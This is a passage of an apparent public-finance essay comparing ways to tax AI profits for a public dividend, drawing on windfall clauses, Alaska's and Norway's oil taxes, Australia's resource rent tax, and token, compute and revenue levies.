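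Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that companies could gain from signing even a very large pledge. In their model, companies race to build an extremely powerful AI system. Safety work slows a company down, but if the winner has neglected it, a disaster may destroy the gains for everyone. When the winner has to give away its profit, losing the race matters less, so every company has less reason to neglect safety.

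In one case, two companies each regard a victory by the other as half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the model's equations give a 23% chance of disaster, and each company's expected payoff is 0.58, on a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and winning safely is worth 1. If both pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero and each company's expected payoff is 1 − *d*, where *d* is how bad it considers the donation compared with a disaster. Signing therefore makes both better off if *d* is below about 0.42. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead.

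The result requires a much stronger pledge than the one in the illustrative schedule. If companies gave away 10% of the prize and *d* were 0.4, the risk would fall only from 23% to 22%, and both companies would be very slightly worse off than without the clause. The model also assumes that the clause applies only once every competitor has signed, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Because it treats the size of the prize as known, it shows why companies might sign, but not how to deal with companies that hide or move their profit.

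### Price shocks and young companies

Baselines work best when a company stays much the same and the price of its product suddenly changes. The European Commission reports that wholesale gas averaged €23 per megawatt-hour from 2018 to 2021, €123 in 2022 and €41 in 2023. A gas producer with the same wells and staff throughout would have earned far more in 2022, and its earlier profit is a reasonable guide to what it would have earned without the price shock. The price is public, so officials can also see when the shock started and faded.

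AI has no such price and no agreed starting date. A company may use a little more AI every year while it also opens offices, changes products and loses customers. Its profit from before AI therefore becomes a worse estimate each year of what it would have earned without AI.

Moving the baseline forward creates a different problem. Suppose the chip designer keeps earning $15 billion a year, and the law always compares the latest year with the four before it. The baseline is $6 billion in the first year, $9 billion in the second, $12 billion in the third and $15 billion in the fourth. The levy shrinks by about $1 billion a year and then disappears, although the profit from AI hasn't changed.

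The rule is least suitable for a company that has previously made only losses. Suppose the chip designer had lost $5 billion in each of the previous four years before earning $15 billion. The EU regulation treats a negative average as zero, so the whole $15 billion would count as excess and the levy would be $4.95 billion. Yet the company would have lost $5 billion over the five years, even before the levy. At an 8% required return, it would need to earn $24.3 billion this year to make up for the earlier losses.

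A return on invested capital gives a young company some baseline, but the company in this example would still owe a levy of $3.63 billion. If the law instead let the company carry its losses forward with interest, it would owe nothing this year.

Congress tried another solution during the Korean War, when it let new companies calculate a baseline from their industry's average rate of return before the war. That works for a new steel mill because older mills have had ordinary years to measure. AI labs have not had an ordinary year, and an industry average that included Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 would be negative.

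## How oil states measure what they are owed

Supporters of an AI dividend often cite Alaska, which pays nearly every resident a share of its oil wealth each autumn. In an "Alaska-style" scheme, the state has to measure what oil companies owe and, separately, decide how much to pay residents from the fund where it saves some of the oil money. The payments don't depend on any company's profit, but measuring what the companies owe has led to disputes that lasted more than a decade.

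### Alaska's royalty, fund and dividend

Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields. Companies lease the land and owe the state a royalty, which is a fixed share of the oil's value at the wellhead (its sale price minus the cost of shipping). The share is usually 12.5% or 16.67%, according to *Order of Operations Presentation* (Stickel, 2026), a forecast by the chief economist of Alaska's Department of Revenue. For the year to June 2027, Stickel assumed an oil price of $62 a barrel and shipping costs of $10.07. This gives a wellhead value of $51.93 and a 12.5% royalty of $6.49, which the company owes even if it loses money on the barrel.

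Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's royalties to go into the Permanent Fund, which invests the money around the world. The legislature can spend the investment earnings but not the deposits. The fund began with $734,000 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). It sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue.

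The dividend competes with schools and health care for this money. A law from the 1980s ties the dividend to the fund's investment earnings over five years, but the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017 (Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024)). In 2025, the governor proposed about $3,900 a person and lawmakers approved $1,000 (KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). The 2026 payment was also $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, and went to nearly 600,000 people (Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026)). Dividends since 2020 have been larger in election years (Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)).

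Alaska can pay its dividend without knowing what any oil company earned. If every producer in the state lost money next year, the dividend could stay the same. Stickel forecast royalties of about $1.25 billion for the year to June 2027, and a quarter of that is only 0.3% of the fund's value. A government could set up an AI dividend the same way, with money from any source, including ordinary taxes. But Alaska took almost 50 years to build its fund, and it still had to work out what companies owed.

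### Valuing oil that nobody buys at the well

A royalty on wellhead value requires a price at the wellhead, but Alaska's North Slope had no independent buyers. The companies that pumped the oil mostly shipped it through their own pipeline, often to their own refineries. The state therefore had to start from the price on the West Coast or the Gulf Coast and subtract the cost of shipping the oil there.

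In 1977, the year the oil began to flow, the state sued the producers. The two sides first had to agree on where "the well" was, which took until 1980. The companies wanted to value the oil as it came out of the ground, mixed with water and gas, while the state wanted to value it after cleaning, when it was worth more.

Alaska eventually claimed $902 million in unpaid royalties for 1977 to 1986. ARCO paid $287 million and BP paid $185 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP Settles Alaska Royalty Dispute* (1991). By the time Exxon settled in 1992, the companies had agreed to pay a little over $600 million, and the case had cost the state about $100 million.

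The dividend complicated the lawsuit. Some of the companies argued that no Alaskan jury could be impartial, because every juror might gain from a larger fund. A federal judge stepped aside because he received the dividend. The legislature then passed laws to keep the lawsuit's proceeds out of the dividend. A national AI dividend would give every juror in the country a similar interest in what AI companies owed.

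Pipeline charges caused a longer series of disputes. When one group owns both an oil field and the pipeline, the shipping charge is a transfer price, even though regulators supervise it. If the group raises the charge by $1 a barrel, one subsidiary pays the other $1 more. But the wellhead value falls by $1, so the group saves 12.5 cents in royalty and some production tax.

In 1985, six of the pipeline's eight owners agreed to cut their rates and refund $500 million, settling most of an eight-year dispute, according to the Associated Press' *Refunding $500 Million in Alleged Overcharges*. Rates stayed too high under the settlement. In 2002, the state's pipeline regulator found that the rates from 1977 to 1996 had let the owners recover $9.9 billion more than their reasonable costs, as Nelson reported in *RCA* (2002). The regulator's rules prevented it from correcting past rates, according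 to Petroleum News. The regulator's decision was the first to set rates for shipping within Alaska through full litigation instead of a settlement, 26 years into the pipeline's life, according to the Alaska Supreme Court.

Another dispute, over charges from 2009 to 2015, ended in a settlement in 2017. KTOO (2017) reported that the state expected about $165 million in back taxes after nearly a decade of argument, but that a new law let the companies pay with tax credits. The state might therefore have received no cash.

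### Separate accounting for oil profit

Alaska also taxes corporate profit. Until 1978, it used formula apportionment, giving equal weight to a company's payroll, property and sales in the state. This worked badly for oil. The Alaska Supreme Court noted in *Atlantic Richfield Co. v. State* (1985) that the formula valued the Prudhoe Bay field at about 1% of its actual worth, because it counted only what the companies had paid for the wells and the lease. Alaska accounted for about 10% of the payroll, 12% of the sales and 50% of the property of one producer, Sohio. The formula would have attributed roughly 24% of Sohio's profit to Alaska, although more than 90% of the company's oil came from the state.

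From 1978 to 1981, the state instead tried to isolate the profit from producing Alaskan oil. This method, called separate accounting, started with the wellhead value and subtracted royalties, production costs, other taxes, exploration and overhead. The state treated $6.77 of the roughly $26.64 in revenue per barrel as taxable production profit.

The companies objected that much of the work of finding the oil had taken place outside Alaska. Separate accounting let them deduct their geologists' pay, but they argued that the state was still taxing the profit from the geologists' work as if they had earned it in Alaska. The court replied that they could also deduct that profit if they reported it to shareholders in the same way. More importantly, it held that crude oil has a market value before anyone refines it, so the state could separate production profit from the rest of the business.

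Alaska won in 1985, but it had already repealed the tax because losing might have cost it $1.8 billion. In 1993, the Alaska Supreme Court was still deciding ARCO's tax for 1978 to 1981 in *State of Alaska, Department of Revenue v. Atlantic Richfield Company*. In *Sponsor Statement*, which argues for bringing back separate accounting, state senator Wielechowski notes that Alaska never reinstated it.

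This is the closest of Alaska's methods to a tax on AI-attributable profit. It depended on a market price for oil at the point where production ended and refining began, but the insurer has no market price for a claim that its AI has half processed.

### From gross value to net profit

Alaska charges a production tax on top of the royalty. In 2006, it changed the tax base from gross value to net profit so that a field with high costs would owe less. The new rate was 22.5%, rising when the net value passed $40 a barrel, according to *Aces oil tax*.

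A year later, the Alaska Department of Revenue (2007) expected the tax to raise over $800 million less in the 2008 fiscal year than its sponsors had predicted, mainly because companies reported higher costs. Petroleum News reported that the tax would bring in $1.3 billion at $60 oil instead of more than $2 billion, and that forecast costs had doubled from $7.27 to $14.56 a barrel. The higher costs may well have been real, since drilling was becoming more expensive around the world. Even so, the state had chosen a tax base without knowing how much companies would deduct, even to within a factor of two.

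The legislature revised the tax within months. *Legal Developments in 2007 Affecting the Oil and Gas Exploration and Production* reports that the revision raised the base rate to 25%, with a maximum of 50%, and limited deductible operating costs at older fields to their 2006 level plus 3% a year. In 2013, the legislature replaced the rising rates with a flat 35% and new credits, which were still in force in late 2026.

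Stickel's forecast shows how the tax works on an average barrel:

| Step | Dollars per barrel |
|---|---|
| Market price | 62.00 |
| Shipping | −10.07 |
| Wellhead value | 51.93 |
| Deductible operating and capital costs | −40.27 |
| Net value for the production tax | 11.66 |

If companies reported 10% higher costs, the net value would fall by about 35%, while the wellhead value wouldn't change. Stickel expected the production tax to raise $294 million, less than a quarter of what royalties would bring in. (He made the forecast before a war with Iran pushed up oil prices in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, reports an estimated surplus of nearly $600 million.)

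He also compared three hypothetical companies that each pump 150,000 barrels a day. The table gives their yearly costs and production tax in millions of dollars, with the 12.5% royalty added for comparison.

| | Low-cost | Mid-cost | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 900 | 1,500 | 2,600 |
| Royalty | 355 | 355 | 355 |
| Production tax | 164.8 | 99.5 | 39.6 |
| Production tax if costs rise by 104.5 | 128.3 | 99.5 | 39.6 |

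The extra costs reduce the low-cost company's production tax by 22%. The mid-cost company's tax doesn't fall because it already pays the legal minimum, 4% of wellhead value. A company at the minimum therefore gains nothing this year by inflating its costs. The minimum protects revenue by bringing back part of the old tax on gross value. The high-cost company pays less than the minimum because of credits for new fields, and it can carry its extra costs forward.

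Auditors found fairly small errors in what companies reported. Official tables in *DOR/TAX Audit Update to Senate Finance Committee* (Wielechowski, 2025) show that companies reported $29.1 billion of production tax for 2006 to 2012. Auditors demanded about $970 million more, or 3.3%, which is much less than the gaps in the Amazon and Facebook cases. Interest raised the total demanded to $1.57 billion. In January 2019, about $794 million was still unpaid and in dispute, and auditors had only just finished the audits for 2012.

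The outcomes of many of these disputes are not public. Brooks (2025) reports in *Despite Alaska lawmakers’ veto override, getting an answer on oil tax settlements* that Alaska's legislative auditor had tried since 2020 to examine settlements with oil companies but had not received the necessary information. Legislators had to override the governor's veto to pass a law requiring its release.

Legal form also affects what companies owe. Hilcorp bought BP's Alaskan business but doesn't owe the state's corporate income tax because it is an S corporation. An S corporation's owners pay tax on its profit themselves, and Alaska has no personal income tax. Closing this gap would raise about $100 million a year, according to The Alaska Current's *As legislators eye higher taxes on some oil companies* (2026). The governor rejected the change in July 2026 (Stone, *Dunleavy, rejecting corporate tax change,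 calls third Alaska LNG special session*, 2026).

Some legislators now want to stop basing the tax on net profit. KTOO's *Major oil tax rewrite headlines new Alaska Senate draft* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft would replace the production tax with a flat 17.5% tax on gross value. Oil companies and other opponents reply that such a tax would deter investment because drilling in Alaska is expensive. They have a point, since the high-cost company in Stickel's example would owe the tax despite having no profit.

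### Norway's norm price, ring fence and direct share

Norway taxes oil profit at 78%, so a company could save a lot of tax by selling oil to its own refinery at a low price. To prevent this, a public council applies the arm's-length standard by setting a norm price for each type of crude oil, based on what unrelated buyers would have paid. If the norm price is $62 and a company sells a barrel to its refinery for $50, it pays tax as if it had received $62.

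The council can do this because buyers and sellers trade similar North Sea oil every day. The market for Norwegian gas is less uniform, so Norway generally bases the tax on actual sale prices, and officials have to check sales between related companies.

The 78% rate combines two taxes. On $100 million of profit, the ordinary corporate tax takes 22%, or $22 million. A special tax takes 71.8% of the remaining $78 million, or $56 million. Since 2022, the special tax has worked much like a cash-flow tax, with refunds for losses.

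A ring fence separates offshore production from a company's other business. A company can combine profits and losses across its offshore fields, but it can't use losses from a business on land to reduce the special tax. It can still gain by relabeling onshore costs as offshore, because each dollar it relabels saves it another 56 cents in tax. Officials can often check this by looking at what a ship or a drilling crew was doing. Under an AI ring fence, they would have to divide the pay of engineers who improve a search engine and an AI model in the same week.

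Since 1985, the Norwegian state has also owned direct shares in oil and gas fields, separately from its shares in the oil company Equinor. If the state holds 30% of a field that costs $10 billion to develop, it pays $3 billion and receives 30% of the output. It doesn't have to measure its partners' profit or estimate a normal return. The private partners share the costs, so they also have a reason to challenge an operator that inflates them. Petoro, the state company that manages these shares, reported net cash flow of 528 billion kroner in 2022, when gas prices were exceptionally high, and 277 billion in 2023. But if a field fails, the state loses its investment.

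Norway has an elaborate system for measuring its oil income, which goes into a wealth fund worth roughly $2 trillion. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value on the national budget in an average year. Unlike Alaska, Norway pays no individual dividend.

### Australia's growing deductions

Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax takes 40% of the profit from an offshore project, after deductions meant to leave investors a normal return. It raised only about A$1 billion a year in the late 2010s, while Australia was becoming one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas.

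One reason was how gas is priced when it passes between two stages of the same project. The tax covers extracting the gas but not turning it into liquefied natural gas (LNG), and in many projects the same owners do both. Suppose extraction and liquefaction each cost $4 a unit, including a normal return, and the LNG sells for $12. The gas price is $4 if it is based on the cost of extraction, and $8 if it is based on the LNG price minus the cost of liquefaction. Where there is no comparable sale or agreed price, the rules normally use the midpoint, $6, so only half of the $4 of economic rent is taxed.

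The Shapley value would also give the midpoint if the gas and the plant were each worthless without the other. The midpoint is a defensible convention, but someone who thinks the public owns all the rent from its gas would have chosen $8.

The other reason was the treatment of unused deductions. Until 2019, deductions for some exploration costs grew each year by the long-term government bond rate plus 15 percentage points. With a bond rate of 4%, a $1 billion deduction would grow to $5.7 billion in ten years. The high rate compensated explorers for the risk that they would never have enough income to use the deduction, but it was far more generous than necessary for projects likely to succeed. By 2015–16, companies had A$238 billion of deductions to carry forward. The government later reduced the rate for exploration to the bond rate plus five points, at which the same deduction would grow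 to $2.4 billion.

In 2023, the Australian government announced a cap on deductions for LNG projects, which generally applies from seven years after production begins. Under the cap, most deductions can offset no more than 90% of a project's receipts in a year. A project with receipts of A$10 billion must therefore pay tax on at least A$1 billion, which comes to at least A$400 million, however large its unused deductions. The government expected the cap to raise an extra A$2.4 billion over four years, partly by bringing payments forward.

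Australia's new minimum works out at 4% of receipts, much like Alaska's minimum of 4% of wellhead value. Both governments tried to tax profit and then added what amounts to a small levy on revenue. Australia's minimum still depends on the gas price between the two stages, because that price determines the receipts.

AI labs could enter a similar tax with large deductions. If a lab carried forward $100 billion of deductions at 9% a year, it would need $9 billion of annual profit just to stop the total from growing.

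### How AI differs from oil

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical unit | A barrel, which a meter can count | Tokens or computing time, whose value varies widely |
| Outside price | Daily trading in similar crude oil | Prices for access to models, but seldom for whole models or internal use |
| Location | Fixed | Companies can copy models and choose where to build data centers |
| Ownership of the resource | Often public | Mostly private |
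| Costs | Many belong to one field | Research, chips and staff often serve several products |

A state can calculate a royalty from the number of units and their price, but to tax net profit it must also be able to separate out the relevant costs. Even with oil's advantages, Alaska took 15 years to settle its main royalty case and badly misjudged the deductions for its net-profit tax. AI would probably be harder to measure than oil in every respect except the physical count, since computers can record tokens as reliably as meters record barrels.

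An AI norm price would also be hard to keep up to date. A Norwegian official can compare two kinds of crude by their density and sulfur content, but two AI models can differ in how well they do hundreds of tasks. A cheaper model may replace both before the comparison is finished.

Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because companies can't move existing fields elsewhere, though they can decline to invest in new ones. A government that owns the oil can also set its terms before a company drills. AI companies have already built their models, so a government would be imposing new terms on assets it never leased to them.

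Oil taxes also cover only part of the profit that oil makes possible. Norway doesn't try to measure how much an airline gains from jet fuel, and Alaska's separate accounting deliberately left out the profit from refining. A royalty on AI sellers would similarly miss the gains the call center kept. This is acceptable if the aim is to charge for a resource, but not if the aim is to share all the gains from AI.

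### Training data as a common resource

Some supporters of an AI dividend argue that the public does own part of the resource. AI models learn from text, images and computer code that millions of people made, and they build on research that governments paid for. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed a "data dividend" in 2019, arguing that people should share in the wealth created from their data. On this view, AI companies owe the public for using a shared resource, much as oil companies owe a royalty.

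The argument gives a reason to share AI profit even if nobody has lost a job. It also avoids some of the problems of attribution. Alaska's 12.5% royalty is a price for permission to take the oil, not an estimate of how much of a company's profit the oil caused. A government could likewise charge a flat percentage for the use of common knowledge.

One objection is that data and research don't run out. The Alaska Supreme Court cited a case about Montana's coal tax, in which the tax was justified partly because mining "depletes the resource base" of the state. Training a model on an encyclopedia doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. Supporters can reply that use may still do harm, for example if readers stop visiting the websites that supplied the text and those sites close, though that would be a reason to compensate the websites.

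Much of the data also has private owners. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The money was for authors and publishers, who might see a public dividend funded by a charge on the same books as a second taking. The common-resource argument is stronger for old works that nobody owns and for government-funded research.

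Public research raises a different problem because governments usually publish it for anyone to use for free. Drug companies, chipmakers and farms also benefit from it, and they already pay ordinary taxes on what they earn. A special charge on AI would need a reason to treat AI companies differently. Supporters could argue that AI companies use public research on a larger scale, but they would then have to measure that use.

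It is also unclear which public should receive the money. Alaska's oil lies within the state, but a model's training data come from people in nearly every country. If an American lab paid a 5% royalty on revenue of $100 billion, the $5 billion would come to about $15 per US resident or 60 cents per person worldwide. The argument from common ownership seems to favor paying everyone in the world, but most current proposals would pay US residents.

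## Taxing AI revenue, tokens or computing power

Alaska and Australia both combined a tax on profit with a small minimum charge on gross value. A government could instead ignore profit and charge AI companies based on amounts that invoices and meters already record. The main options are revenue, tokens, computing power and electricity.

| Base | Who could count it | Existing records | Who is likely to bear the cost | How a company could shrink the count |
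|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | The seller | Invoices and accounts | Customers and the seller's shareholders | Sell AI in a bundle with other products |
| Tokens | The AI provider or its cloud company | Billing and server logs | Customers and the provider's shareholders | Split text into fewer tokens, or run a model privately |
| Computing power | The data center operator | Logs of chip use | AI developers and other cloud customers | Use more efficient software, or compute abroad |
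| Electricity | The utility | Meter readings | Data centers and their customers | Generate power on site, or move |

A seller can pass most of a tax on to customers who have no good untaxed alternative. If a free model is almost as good as the seller's, customers will leave when the price rises, so shareholders bear more of the tax.

### Counting sales, computing and electricity

Revenue has the best records because customers hold copies of the invoices. Deciding which sales count as AI is harder, and companies such as Microsoft don't report AI revenue separately. Suppose a company sells office software for $20 a month and an AI assistant for $10. If it sells both together for $30 and attributes $25 to the software, its AI revenue halves. A search engine that answers questions with its own model may have advertising revenue but no AI revenue.

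A tax on AI revenue is also harder to apply when a lab sells through another company. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a lab's model and keeps $20, the lab may report revenue of $100 or $80, depending on which company controls the service under accounting rules. A 3% levy on the lab would be $3 or $2.40. If the law also taxes the cloud company's full receipts, the two companies can avoid one of the taxes by merging.

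A tax on computing power could use data center operators' logs of which customers used which chips and for how long, or it could apply to the number of floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that improves its software so that a model writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, which halves the tax. The company does save chips and power, but it owes less tax just as its AI becomes cheaper to run and probably more profitable.

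Utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out that separating AI use from other use is much harder. For example, a search engine's servers produce search results and, indirectly, data for training AI. Taxing all of a data center's electricity avoids having to separate the uses, but it also taxes storing bank records and hosting websites. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. If such a tax covers only power bought from a utility, a company could avoid it by installing its own gas turbines.

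A tax could also be based on reserved capacity, which contracts record. In Ohio, an electricity tariff makes large data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contracted for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A charge on reserved capacity wouldn't fall in a month of low use, but a company could reduce it by reserving less.

### The token-tax proposals

In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, as Digital Today reported. He would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices. Mallory McMorrow, then running for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a token tax on all companies that use AI to fund aid programs such as Medicaid. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* reports that she also proposed a separate retraining fund, paid for by companies that automate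 jobs.

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, which is roughly the employer payroll tax rate. He would reserve the money for displaced workers. Amodei's 3% levy would apply to revenue from model use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei called the levy a "reasonable solution to the problem" although it went against his own economic interest.

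The same article describes an August 2026 House bill sponsored by Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee. Major AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Casar argues that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, and that the tax would work even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made a profit.

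People call all of these token taxes, but Cuban's depends on the number of tokens, while Weinberg's depends on their price, which makes it much closer to a revenue levy. The table compares a charge of 50 cents per million tokens with a 3% revenue levy, for a provider that sells $1 billion of tokens a year. It assumes that customers buy ten times as many tokens when the price falls tenfold.

| | Before | After a tenfold price fall |
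|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Fixed charge as a share of the price | 5% | 50% |
| Revenue levy as a share of the price | 3% | 3% |
| Fixed charge for the year | $50 million | $500 million |
| Revenue levy for the year | $30 million | $30 million |

Customers may well buy more tokens when prices fall. In June 2026, Fortune reported an economist's warning that companies were spending more on AI because tokens had become cheaper.

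### Dave Friedman's objections

One objection in the commentator Dave Friedman's reply to Cuban is that the number of tokens is a poor measure of value. A million tokens might be spam or high-value legal analysis, as The AI Daily Brief summarizes the argument.

He also objects that AI providers control how tokens are counted. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens, and each provider can write its own. One tokenizer might split "automation" into three tokens while another treats it as one. The same content can take two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. A provider can't easily change the tokenizer of a finished model, but it can design the next one to use fewer tokens. Casar would count both tokens and computing power to reduce the incentive to do this.

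Friedman's third objection is that prices fall too fast for a fixed charge. He estimates that they fall about two-hundredfold a year, which would cut a $10 price to 5 cents and make Cuban's charge ten times the new price. That rate probably applies to models of the same ability, since the newest models remain much more expensive. Even so, Congress would have to keep cutting the charge. Weinberg's surcharge and Amodei's levy avoid this problem because they are percentages.

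Finally, Friedman argues that taxing domestic providers subsidizes foreign ones. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, has made the same point. The objection is strong against a tax that covers only companies based in the United States, but weaker against a tax on sales to American customers, which foreign providers would also owe. Under either design, though, Cuban's exemption for open-source models would let an American company avoid the tax by running a free Chinese model on its own servers.

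### Auditing a token count

Irwin and colleagues support a token tax set as a percentage of the bill. They want cloud companies to keep independent logs of token use so that tax officials can compare them with what AI providers report. This check would work best when the provider rents its computers from another company. Google runs its models in its own data centers, so the same company would owe the tax and keep the logs.

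The logs may also miss reasoning tokens hidden from outsiders. If officials can't verify a count, Irwin and colleagues would adapt Norway's norm price and charge for the average number of tokens that each type of model uses. That average may be far from actual use in a given case, because a model can answer a question in one line or work on a program all day. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that these inspections would be necessary for now, because nobody has solved the problems with the other two methods.

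These checks matter less when the tax is a percentage of the price, because an official can add up invoices without knowing how many tokens each one covers. The token count still matters for flat monthly subscriptions if the law taxes only some uses, and for AI that a company runs for itself. A company that runs a free model on its own chips has no invoice for tokens and no cloud provider to report them. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. This register would require far more monitoring than an ordinary sales tax.

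### Equal revenue and unequal rent

A levy on revenue takes the same amount from companies with equal revenue, even if their profits are very different. The table compares two invented companies, a lab and a reseller, in millions of dollars. The lab has $1 billion of capital and the reseller has $500 million, and investors in both need an 8% return.

| | Lab with a leading model | Reseller of AI services |
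|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit before the levy | 400 | 50 |
| Normal return | 80 | 40 |
| Economic rent | 320 | 10 |
| 3% revenue levy | 30 | 30 |
| Levy as a share of rent | 9% | 300% |

The reseller keeps $20 million, half of what its investors need, so it will eventually have to raise its prices or close. The lab still has $290 million of rent. A tax of about 18% on rent would raise the same $60 million, $58 million from the lab and $2 million from the reseller, but officials would have to measure the rent.

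Cato Institute (2026) makes this objection to Senator Wyden's proposed tax on data centers' revenue. In its example, a data center has revenue of $220 million and a pretax profit margin of 15%, so each percentage point of a revenue levy would cost it $2.2 million, or 6.7% of its profit. At a 3% margin, each point would take a third of the profit. Wyden's draft would also end the immediate deduction for data centers' equipment, according to Leddy, and that change would raise more from companies with taxable profit.

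### Taxing final use and sparing businesses

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax AI services when people consume them and exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things. Suppose a hospital can process its records with AI for $90 or by hand for $100. A 20% tax raises the cost of AI to $108, so the hospital does the work by hand. The government collects nothing, and the work uses $10 more in resources than necessary. Value-added taxes avoid this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases.

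On this reasoning, Korinek and Lockwood approve of taxes on tokens, digital services and the services of robots, as long as only final consumers pay. They treat taxes on computing power and on robots themselves as taxes on capital, which would discourage investment, and see them as a fallback for governments that can't raise enough from consumption. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes their comparison of a computing tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". If chipmakers earn monopoly rents, Korinek and Lockwood would tax those rents rather than the use of chips.

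A general consumption tax also taxes rent without anyone having to measure it. If the tax is 25% of the price before tax, someone who receives $100 of AI rent can buy $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. A consumption tax at rate τ works like a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on rents, wages and existing wealth. So it also falls on people who have lost wages to AI, which is why Korinek and Lockwood combine it with equal payments to everyone. An owner who reinvests the rent doesn't pay the tax until they spend the money.

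They also consider a government that can't raise its consumption tax any further and can't tell rent from the normal return on capital. The best single tax rate on the two combined is higher than the best rate on the normal return alone, because taxing rent doesn't discourage investment. The rate should be higher still if a few people receive most of the rent. So a government could defend taxing the two together without knowing how much of each it is taxing.

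Exempting businesses would be a problem for an AI dividend. The call center buys all its AI as a business, so a token tax on final use would collect nothing from its $5 million of AI purchases or its $3 million gain. A final-use tax on AI alone would mostly cover personal subscriptions to chatbots and similar services.

Korinek and Lockwood give different advice for a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn. Consumption taxes would miss most of that income, so governments would have to tax AI capital, including computing power. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks these changes would be less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, because most rich countries already tax consumption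 and capital income. He doubts that people could tax AI systems they no longer controlled.

### Rent that leaves as a license fee

The case for a revenue levy is stronger in a country that imports its AI. Leonard Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a country like the United Kingdom, where companies pay license fees to an AI owner abroad. In the model, the owner's rent is about 13% of national output. The table shows what the government collects from capital once AI has automated most work, and how much of the country's capital foreigners own by the end of the simulation.

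| Policy | Government revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Corporate tax doesn't reach the fees, because they are deductible, and competition removes most other profit. The robot tax falls on machines that earn an ordinary return. The last two policies tax the rent whether the servers are in London or Oregon.

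These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Wossnig assumes that the rent is a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, and doesn't estimate it from data. AI labs were mostly losing money when he wrote, so this share is a guess about a mature industry. The "revenue" levy in the model falls on AI's value added, so its 10% rate isn't comparable with Amodei's 3%. The 30% tax on license fees is higher than tax treaties usually allow.

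The foreign owner can also spend its money only on the country's own assets. If it instead took all its rent home as goods, foreign ownership would fall to zero.

The model does not include tokens, so Wossnig's rejection of token taxes rests on an argument like Friedman's, not on the simulation. That argument applies mainly to taxes like Cuban's. A token tax set as a percentage of the price would probably perform much like the revenue levy he recommends.

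Two extensions make the levies look less attractive. If the owner can book the fees through a low-tax country, combined revenue falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. If AI companies respond to the levies by supplying less AI, output falls to about four fifths of its untaxed level, a loss much larger than the revenue. Wossnig calls the size of that loss illustrative.

### Whether the levy changes the decision to automate

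*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why a levy that shares profits may do nothing to slow automation. In the paper's model, a company that automates a task saves on wages, but the worker who loses the job spends less. Most of the lost sales fall on the company's competitors, so each company automates more than would be best for all of them together.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker finds other income worth 30% of the lost wage and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. With ten equal companies, each loses $3.50. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. The share of tasks that each company automates is

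α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

where *s* is the $70 saving, ℓ is the $35 of lost sales, *N* is the ten companies and *k* is the $100. Each company automates 66.5% of its tasks. If the companies could make a binding agreement, each would count the full $35 and automate 35%.

A tax on profit at rate *t* leaves a company with (1 − *t*) of its profit. The choice that maximizes profit before tax therefore also maximizes it after tax, so the company still automates 66.5% of its tasks whether the tax rate is 25% or 50%. This holds only if the tax treats all costs alike. If companies can deduct wages immediately but must spread the deduction for equipment over several years, a profit tax makes automation slightly less attractive.

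Amodei's 3% levy would slightly change how much companies automate. If AI sellers passed all of it on, the cost of AI would rise from $30 to $30.90 and companies would automate 65.6% of tasks. Reducing automation to 35% would require a charge of $31.50 per automated task, more than the price of the AI.

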